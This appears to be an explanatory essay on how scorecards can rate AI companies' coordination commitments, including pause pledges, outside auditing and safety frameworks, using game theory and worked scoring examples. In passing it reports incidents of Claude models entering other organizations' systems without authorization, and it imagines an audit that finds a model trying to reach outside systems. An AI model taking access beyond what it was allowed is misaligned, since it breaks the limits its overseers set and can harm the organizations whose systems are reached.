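# Rating AI companies and countries on whether they keep coordination standards

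## What these ratings measure and why words can earn credit

AI safety ratings, also called scorecards, compare the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and sometimes the governments that oversee them, on how they handle the dangers of those systems. A rating applies the same indicators to every company. An indicator is a question with a rule for what counts as a pass. For example, "Does the company admit outside testers?" becomes an indicator only when the rater has decided which testers count, what access they must have, and how long before release they must have it.

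Several groups publish scorecards of AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford, scores how much developers disclose about their models. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how companies manage severe risks. AI Lab Watch, a site by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored developers on what they do to avert catastrophe. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which records whether companies did what they promised at a summit in 2024.

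Much of what these scorecards cover would be worth doing even if no rival did it. A company that secures its models against theft, for example, is safer whatever its rivals do. A coordination standard is a rule of conduct whose benefit depends largely on rivals keeping it too. The clearest example is a rule to pause at an agreed danger threshold, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* in 2023. Under their proposal, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, and the others, once notified, also pause related work until adequate safeguards are in place. If only the first developer pauses, another will develop the capability a little later, perhaps with less care. The principle has plenty of stated support. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that labs should pause on detecting sufficiently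 dangerous capabilities.

Outside testing and incident reporting are partly like this. A developer that reports its accidents gives its critics and competitors information they can use, and it learns little in return if nobody else reports.

### Why a company may prefer that only its rivals keep the rule

Suppose two companies, A and B, have agreed to pause at some threshold, and each can keep or break the agreement. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first. Higher is better.

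| | B keeps the pause | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pause** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A breaks it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the pause, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by racing ahead to take the market. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by pausing alone and 1 by joining the race. A gets more by breaking the pause in both cases. B reasons the same way, so they end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A does best when B pauses and A does not.

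In the summer of 2026, the news site Axios also called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes an industry that might be safer if everyone slowed down, but in which any lab that slows down alone risks defeat. Experts similarly told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that no single company can credibly slow down by itself, so the labs want someone neutral to verify a slowdown and hold all of them to it at once.

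But the payoffs may differ between companies. One that takes the danger seriously might value racing past a paused rival at 2 instead of 4. It then keeps the pause if B keeps it (3 against 2) and breaks it if B breaks it (1 against 0). We can call a company with these payoffs sincere and one with the payoffs in the table insincere, using the words only to describe what each would do, not how its executives feel. Two sincere companies can hold a pause if each believes the other is sincere. A rating could help by giving them grounds for that belief.

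A rating could also change the payoffs. Suppose investors, recruits and governments treat a well-rated company better, and this treatment is worth *r*. An insincere company now compares 3 + *r* for keeping the pause with 4 for breaking it if its rival keeps it, and *r* with 1 if its rival breaks it. If *r* is above 1, keeping the pause is the better choice in both cases. But this works only if the rater rewards companies for keeping the pause. If it rewards them for promising to, both companies will promise, break the promise and get 1 + *r*.

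### The standards on offer in late 2026

A rater has to choose which rules to hold companies to. The main candidates are these:

- The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework (a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them) and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds.
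- The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice of July 2025, a voluntary route to showing compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, bring in outside evaluators and report serious incidents.
- The standards framework that AI executives offered the G7 governments at Evian in June 2026, with a US-led standards body at its centre.
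- The calls for tools to pace AI development, above all "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published on 28 July 2026.

The first two contain rules that a company can keep or break today, but they leave a good deal to the company's judgment. Under the Seoul text, each developer sets its own thresholds with outside input, so two signers may both keep their commitments and stop at quite different points.

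The G7 offer was even looser, since the executives never presented one agreed text. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, wanted a technical body that could revise its standards every quarter. *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a coalition of democracies to control access to the technology, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI rejected that idea. Hassabis gave more detail about his proposal a month later. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and passing could later become a condition of entry to the US market. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

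*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September the three labs were planning the body themselves, under that name. In the Chinese financial press, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) listed its intended tasks, including setting rules for reporting incidents, creating a scheme to accredit auditors, and deciding how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The last task would be especially useful to a rater. The launch date under discussion was the end of 2026 or early 2027.

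Enforcement is the weak point. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the offer but argued that voluntary compliance makes the result "only a suggestion, not a standard". For comparison, it cited the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write rules against money laundering, and whose blacklist shuts countries that don't comply out of financial markets.

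"Pacing the Frontier" says that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It does not ask any lab to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and by 4 August it had more than 1,300 signers, according to Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. Because it asks only a government to act, signers cannot breach it, and a scorecard can record only that they signed.

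Later calls came closer to a rule. In September five state legislators behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the labs to immediately set up a pacing framework that the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The same month Amodei proposed permanent access for outside evaluators, common safety standards among the labs, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed his call, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that labs already have good reason to move at a safe pace. More than 20 political leaders asked for mandatory testing before release and for an international institution that would convene governments when AI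 systems cross set capability thresholds. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that they did not name the thresholds.

The newest text with duties for companies is the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which governments and companies signed on 9 November. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, and a rater could check whether these exist. The clause on outside evaluation is weaker because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company might satisfy it without changing anything. The declaration sets no shared risk limits, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's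 Paris Call*. The list of signers also needs checking, because the Dutch government names nine states and nine companies, while Stanciuc names six states and ten companies.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that by the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. How much credit should companies get on a scorecard for these appeals?

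Under the payoffs above, a company's call for a coordinated pause says very little about whether it is sincere. An insincere company also prefers the outcome in which everyone pauses (3) to the one in which nobody does (1), so it has its own reasons to call for a rule that binds everyone, and would go on breaking any rule that did not. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, writes that the executives' proposals could be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of labs that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules. Neither suspicion proves bad faith. Sincere and insincere companies could equally well make these appeals, so a rater needs other evidence to tell them apart.

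Economists call messages like these cheap talk, because a false one is as easy to send as a true one. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to mislead. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both gain if each says honestly which way he will swerve. But every company gains when its rival pauses, so every company has a reason to say "we will pause if you do", whether or not it means it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about promises in general in 1990. Promises to pause are also easy to withdraw, and developers have retreated from some of theirs.

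The alternative is a costly signal, an act that is informative because it costs an insincere actor more than a sincere one. The standard model comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see how able an applicant is. Less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2. Schooling makes nobody more productive, but an amount *y* of it costs a less able worker *y* and a more able worker only *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who gets *y\** of schooling nets 2 − *y\**, which is less than the 1 they would earn without it if *y\** is above 1. A more able worker nets 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 if *y\** is below 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more able workers go to school, and employers can infer ability from schooling.

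The same reasoning carries over to ratings. Let *R* be what a company gains from the credit a rater gives for some act. The act separates sincere companies from insincere ones when

cost to the sincere company < *R* < cost to the insincere company.

Take a reward of 10 and four things a company might do to earn it. The costs are again invented.

| Act | Cost to sincere company | Cost to insincere company | Net gain, sincere | Net gain, insincere | Who does it |
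|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a pledge to pause | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | Both |
| Give an outsider power to halt a release | 4 | 15 | 6 | −5 | Sincere only |
| Host a large safety conference | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| Host a still larger one | 12 | 12 | −2 | −2 | Neither |

The conferences are far more expensive than the pledge but reveal no more about the host. If an act is equally expensive for every company, raising the expense only changes whether all of them do it or none do. An act distinguishes between companies when it burdens some more than others. Granting the power to halt a release does this because companies expect different consequences: one that would have stopped anyway loses some time and flexibility, while one that meant to release regardless expects to lose the release.

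*A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism* (Freese, 2026) argues that the public is relying on voluntary restraint if the developer sets the threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it, stands to lose from stopping and makes the final decision. That restraint may work well until keeping the promise means delaying a product or letting a competitor move ahead.

Sharing power over releases distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones only when the reward is between 4 and 15. Below 4, even the sincere company declines, and above 15, the insincere company accepts too. Part of the reward is standing. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have", as TechCentral reported. A very influential scorecard could therefore make the two kinds of company harder to tell apart. This matters less here than in Spence's model, where schooling serves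 only as a signal, because an outsider with power to halt a release can use it whatever the company's reason for agreeing. A rater who cares more about conduct than character loses nothing when the insincere company accepts, provided the outsider's power is real.

Costs also depend on a company's size, not just its sincerity. Suppose a pre-release audit costs a small, sincere developer 12 and a large, insincere one 6. If the reward is 10, only the insincere company commissions the audit, and the scorecard ranks it above the sincere one. Opponents of the labs' standards plans have a similar worry. Ferguson warned that coordination among the leading labs could look like "moat digging", and 李 reported fears that the new authority would raise a barrier against open-source developers. Indicators based on who has the power to stop a release are less prone to this error than indicators based on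 spending.

### Whether a public pledge has value of its own

If pledges don't help tell companies or countries apart, a rater might ignore them. Philosophers have argued over a version of this question in debates about virtue-signalling, which usually means saying or doing something mainly to look good, without behaving as that suggests.

In *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke criticize people who contribute to public moral talk in order to convince others that they are morally respectable. They argue that when many people do this, they outbid one another with ever stronger claims, and listeners grow cynical about all moral talk, including the honest kind. Neil Levy replied in *Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous* (2021) that signalling is a proper function of moral talk. He uses "virtue signalling" more broadly, without implying hypocrisy, and argues that when many people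 state a view publicly and confidently, they give others evidence that it deserves to be taken seriously.

"Pacing the Frontier" gives each side some support. Levy's argument fits because the signers work for competing labs. If a lab doubts that its rivals see the danger, their chief scientists' signatures are some evidence that they do, and sincere companies need that kind of knowledge before they can hold a pause together. The differences in the share of staff who signed are also informative. A tally in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, using head counts from LinkedIn.

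But winning broad support meant weakening the letter's content. The same blogger, who admired the letter, explained that its wording let people sign without believing that the time to act had come or endorsing any particular view of the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, called it "softpedaling". The wider the range of people who can sign comfortably, the less a signature shows about any one signer's views. Employees also do not decide whether their company pauses.

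Tosi and Warmke's worry applies more to the scorecard than to the letter. If a rater awards points for statements, companies have a reason to issue more and stronger ones, and readers have a reason to discount them all. A rater can keep most of what Levy values by recording each pledge beside the score, with its date and exact wording, but giving no points for it. Anyone can then see what a company has said it believes and compare its later conduct with that.

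## Turning promises into indicators that can be checked

A record of pledges is useful only if a rater can later tell whether the company kept them. Many pledges fail this test because no conduct would clearly break them. In 2023, for example, a group of AI companies promised the White House that they would empower their trust and safety teams. Doubling the team's budget would presumably keep that promise, but a company could also claim to have kept it after only giving the team a more impressive name.

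We can call a promise or endorsement a stated commitment if it has no checkable act, trigger or date. In a concrete commitment, the company specifies who will do what, when or on what trigger, and what evidence would show that they did it. Most real pledges are concrete in some respects and vague in others, so a rater has to separate the concrete parts from the vague ones.

### Five questions to ask of a promise

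The table applies five questions to an imaginary pledge on outside testing.

| Question | Answer too vague to check | Answer a rater can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The industry | The company that trains the model |
| What must they do? | Support outside testing | Give two outside testers full access to the model |
| When, or on what trigger? | As appropriate | At least 30 days before each release |
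| What evidence will show it? | None | A statement by the testers listing the access they had |
| Who decides whether they did it? | The company | A body that the company neither pays nor appoints |

A promise that looks solid can have little effect if the condition that triggers it is badly chosen. The first version of the White House commitments, from July 2023, applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company that stayed a little behind the leaders could keep releasing models without the promise ever applying to it. When more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

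The last question is easy to overlook, but it is the one behind Freese's objection to thresholds that developers set and judge themselves.

When a pledge omits a detail needed to check it, such as a deadline, a rater can still write an indicator by supplying that detail. The scorecard should show which parts of each indicator the company promised and which the rater added, because a company that misses a deadline set by the rater can fairly object that it never agreed to that deadline. For a conditional commitment, which binds a company only if its rivals do the same, the rater must also find out whether the rivals did.

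### What an indicator gives credit for

A concrete promise is easier to check than a vague one, but making it still takes little effort. The rater therefore has to decide how much a company or country must do to earn credit on an indicator. The options can be ordered from least to most demanding.

| Rung | What earns credit | Example for outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Endorsement | Agreeing that something matters | Signing a letter in favor of outside testing |
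| 2. Promise | Undertaking to do it | Pledging to hire an outside auditor |
| 3. Written policy | Adopting rules for doing it | Publishing a safety framework that gives testers access before each release |
| 4. Procedure in operation | Doing it | Giving testers that access to the latest model |
| 5. Record of use when costly | Doing it when it hurt | Delaying a valuable release because testers found a problem |
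| 6. Outcome | The harm becoming rarer | Having fewer dangerous failures after release |

The first three rungs consist of words, and a rater can score them from public documents. The fourth and fifth require evidence of what happened inside the company, which is much harder to get but better distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones. An insincere company can write an excellent policy on outside testing, and it will probably let testers in as long as they find nothing that would delay a release. Its conduct is most likely to differ from a sincere company's when testers find something that would.

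Such occasions are rare, so many companies will have no record on the fifth rung. Everyone ultimately cares about outcomes, but a careless company can go years without a disaster, and counts of smaller failures depend on what companies look for and admit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases, all reported by Anthropic itself, in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. A rating that counted disclosed incidents would put these three companies below a rival that had the same failures and kept quiet.

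Companies do not have to climb the ladder in order. Some let outsiders test their models without having promised to. But each indicator should belong to a single rung. "Does the company support outside testing?" is a bad indicator because one scorer might accept a signature on a letter while another requires proof of access.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the first comprehensive attempt to score companies on a set of promises to a government. Seven companies made the promises in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. There were eight commitments:

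- attack their own models to find flaws, known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with other companies and governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- watermark AI-generated audio and images, or otherwise mark where they came from
- report publicly on what models can and cannot do
- do research on risks to society
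- use AI on major social problems such as climate change

The researchers divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the text. For example, the clause on societal risks became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Scoring 16 companies took 480 judgements. The researchers counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, journalism or outside analysis. A company got 1 if it had published enough to show that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise. A 0 can therefore mean that the company did not act or that it did not publish enough to show that it had.

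Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 cases, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 cases (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, and wrote more specific pass rules as disagreements arose.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or 4 of 30, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months before it.

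The indicators differ considerably in how much they require. All 16 companies passed the one on joining a forum for sharing information, because all were members of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the one on sharing information with government, by giving the institute access to new models before and after release. Each indicator adds one point to the total. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Membership itself earned credit on two indicators, but this can explain only about 7 points of the 34-point gap.

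#### Passing without doing anything

Watermarking had the highest average score of any commitment, 92%. But half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and the scorers passed companies by default on indicators that did not apply to them. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, including Apple, which scored 0.

Default passes can substantially raise a company's score. Seven of the 14 passes that Palantir, a data-analysis company, has in the full table of marks are defaults. Four are for watermarking, and three are for the security of model weights, because the scorers did not consider Palantir a developer of frontier models. If we remove the inapplicable indicators from both the passes and the total, Palantir's score falls from 14 out of 30 (47%) to 7 out of 23 (30%). The same correction for watermarking lowers Anthropic's score only slightly, from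 24 out of 30 (80%) to 20 out of 26 (77%).

Palantir's marks also account for a discrepancy in the paper. The abstract gives an average of 17% for the security of model weights, but the main text gives 22.9%. The table has 11 passes out of 48 marks (three indicators for each of 16 companies), which is 22.9%. Without Palantir's three default passes there are 8, which is 17%. The introduction lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored nothing on this commitment, so the 17% seems to come from a version of the marks in which Palantir failed. Both figures also appear in the version that Wang and colleagues published in the proceedings of a conference on AI and ethics. It would be better to leave Palantir out, which gives 8 out of 45, or 18%. Yes-or-no indicators therefore need "not applicable" as a third answer.

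#### Credit for one good step

Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organizations that fight child sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms also prevents the detection of such abuse. They gave the point anyway because their rule was to credit any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other actions worked against the same goal. This kept the scoring consistent, but Meta's point doesn't show that children are safer on balance.

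A rater can avoid this by stating in the pass rule what would disqualify a company. That would have been hard here because the companies also promised, in the same sentence of the commitments, to advance privacy, which encryption arguably does. The two promises can conflict, and the companies didn't indicate which takes priority.

#### Clauses that nobody can decide

For the clause on empowering trust and safety teams, the scorers required a company to name such a team and show that it had enough resources and authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but no trust and safety team, so the result may have depended partly on what the company called its staff. OpenAI passed the clause on advancing AI safety research because it had written a safety framework, which is a policy and not obviously research. Adobe failed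 that clause because the scorers did not count its fairness research as safety research. Other scorers could reasonably have reversed both decisions about the research clause.

The scorers were also stricter about some promises than others. One partnership was enough to pass the indicator on protecting children. But for helping citizens understand "the nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of AI, the scorers required initiatives that covered all four, and nobody passed. OpenAI and Microsoft's $2 million fund for AI education did not count because its description mentioned only capabilities. When a promise is this vague, the score depends mostly on how the rater reads it.

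At the other extreme, every company passed the indicator on reporting what its models can do. Companies have strong commercial reasons to do this anyway, so passing is not evidence that they take their promises seriously. More generally, readers cannot tell from the scores whether the commitments changed what a company did.

The researchers recommended that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show it has been met, and that they fit each company's line of business. They also recommended that companies report publicly on what they did, for instance six months later. They praised a page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the steps it has taken on each. A page like this gives a rater specific claims to check, though it does not prove that the steps were adequate.

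### Rating safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments of 2024 went further and asked companies to publish a safety framework. SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, used everything a company had published, but it now rates only the frameworks. One reason is that a research paper may describe something a company did once, whereas a framework commits it to continuing. Another is that large companies publish more than small ones, which could raise their scores for reasons unrelated to safety.

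The current method comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which the SaferAI team revised in early 2026. The paper scores 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analyzing them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks). For each criterion, a framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully it covers the point. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The criteria have different weights within each group, and the four groups count equally.

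| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
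| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% | 51% |

The last row shows a hypothetical framework that combines the best existing answer to each criterion. It would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. Companies could improve a great deal in governance just by borrowing from one another, but not in risk analysis, where the best answers combined reach only 28%.

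The main weaknesses concern three of the five questions, namely what the company must do, what triggers that action, and who decides. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, so a company can comply by briefly considering a pause and then continuing. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A checkable limit could be an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for chemical weapons, and SaferAI would also accept a clearly described scenario. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Only Anthropic documented anything like an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored 0 on internal audit.

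Companies have a reason to keep the wording of their frameworks vague. California's SB-53, a law on frontier AI, provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and a vague framework is harder to violate. A rating that marks down discretionary wording gives companies a small reason to be more specific.

#### What the scores can and cannot show

A rating of a document can show how much a company has bound itself to do and whether outsiders could recognize a breach. If SaferAI keeps its criteria fixed, its ratings can also show when a new version is weaker than the old one. But the scores quickly go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

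The rating cannot show whether the company follows its framework. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company that is careful in practice but whose framework lacks detail scores too low. The criteria also don't test whether a policy is good, so a company can get credit for setting a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

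These limits affect the rankings. SaferAI puts Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on working out how a disaster might happen and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch, which also looks at conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both rankings could be right about what they measure, but SaferAI's alone is not enough to judge which company behaves more safely. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company it ranks third.

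The percentages mean little without the criteria behind them. Eight companies appear in both SaferAI's ratings and the White House study, and all score 34 to 57 points lower in SaferAI's. OpenAI, for example, gets 33% instead of 83%. The White House study measured whether a company had published evidence of a qualifying step, whereas SaferAI checks whether it has written down the kind of risk management that people expect of a nuclear plant.

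### A worked example: the pledge to hire an outside auditor

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document at the White House. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord lists four layers of control for each company: internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports.

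Under the third layer, as quoted in ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether their "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A rater can fairly treat this as a promise and put it on the second rung, because the accord ends by stating that each company is "committed to doing this". That reading is not obvious, since the accord has no legal weight and describes the four layers as things companies "should" do, as Eastland pointed out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

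In December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates. The two texts together answer the five questions as follows.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | Each of the six companies |
| What must they do? | Hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether their safety controls work |
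| When? | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
| What evidence will show it? | The accord specifies none |
| Who decides whether they did it? | Mainly the company's own board |

The first answer is clear, and the second is nearly clear. Testing only how a model behaves, without looking at the company's controls, would not be enough, because the accord is about whether the controls work. The White House statement in December was looser than the September wording. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the December statement as committing the companies to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", without the word "independent". A rater should use the September wording.

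Whether an auditor is independent is the hardest question to settle. NDTV Profit notes that the accord leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* reads the accord as letting companies choose their own, and counts this as an advantage because it avoids government licensing. The companies will also "aim to have" a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested that auditors report to boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Cato Institute also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break such public promises. For now, a rater needs its own test of independence. It might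 require that the auditor own no stake in the company, earn only a small share of its income from it, and be free to publish findings that the company dislikes.

The signature earns no points. A rater could then write these three indicators, one each for the third, fourth and fifth rungs:

| Rung | Indicator | Rule for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | By 31 December 2026, had the company given an independent auditor a mandate to assess all the controls in the accord? | The company has published the auditor's name and terms. The terms cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models' unintended access to other systems, in both training and deployment. |
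| Procedure in operation | By 30 June 2027, had the auditor finished an assessment? | The auditor has published a signed statement of what it examined, what access it had and which controls did not work. Bad results still count as a pass. |
| Record of use when costly | If the auditor found that a control did not work, did the company fix it before releasing another model that relied on it? | The auditor confirms the repair, with a date earlier than the release. |

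The second indicator gives credit even when the audit's results are bad, because it measures only whether the audit took place. If it required good results, companies would have a reason to look for lenient auditors. If the auditor finished its work and found nothing wrong, the company had no occasion to pass or fail the third indicator, so that indicator is marked "not applicable" and left out of the total. A company that never had the audit fails the third indicator as well as the second, since otherwise it could avoid the third, which is the hardest, by skipping the audit.

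The rater added several parts of these indicators. The companies promised to hire an independent auditor, to have the audit cover the four subjects and to fix any problems, and in December they added the date for hiring. They did not promise to publish anything, to finish by June or to delay a release. A company that misses only these added parts has fallen short of the rater's standard without breaking a promise, and the scorecard should record broken promises separately from other misses. Eastland also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and other signers had committed to independent evaluators before the accord. They can pass with those earlier arrangements, but their passes would not show that the accord had any effect.

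The first of two imaginary companies hires a large accounting firm on 30 December to examine its cybersecurity controls, and the firm reports privately to the board in May. The company has met the White House deadline, but it fails the first indicator because the firm's mandate covers only one of the four subjects. It fails the second because the firm published nothing, and the third because there has been no full audit.

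The second company gives its auditor a full mandate, and the auditor publicly reports that the company's monitoring missed several attempts by a model to get into outside systems. The company releases its next model three weeks later and repairs the monitoring the month after that. It passes the first two indicators and fails the third. A scorecard based only on promises would have given both companies the same mark, and one that penalized bad audit findings would have ranked the second company lower.

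## Scoring pause pledges, retreats and costly actions

The promise to hire an auditor has a date, so a rater can check in January who kept it. A promise to pause at a danger threshold applies only once the threshold is reached, which may take years, and the company can rewrite the promise in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause regardless of what their rivals did.

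### How the pledges changed

Anthropic's retreat is the easiest to trace because the company publishes its safety framework with a log of changes. The first row of the table uses the original wording, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The other rows come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the version Anthropic issued in July.

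| Date | Version | What Anthropic undertook |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | To "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind |
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | To delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | The same, with a note that it may consider pausing in other cases |
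| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | The same, with a revised definition of one danger threshold |

Anthropic explained the February change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic reasoned like a company that expects a payoff of 0 from pausing alone and 1 from joining the race. But it withdrew the promise when, by its own account, the situation it feared "has not yet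 arisen".

The new policy is weaker only in some respects. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models. But the company gave up promises about future models. For example, it no longer unilaterally promises security against very capable attackers, and instead recommends it to the whole industry.

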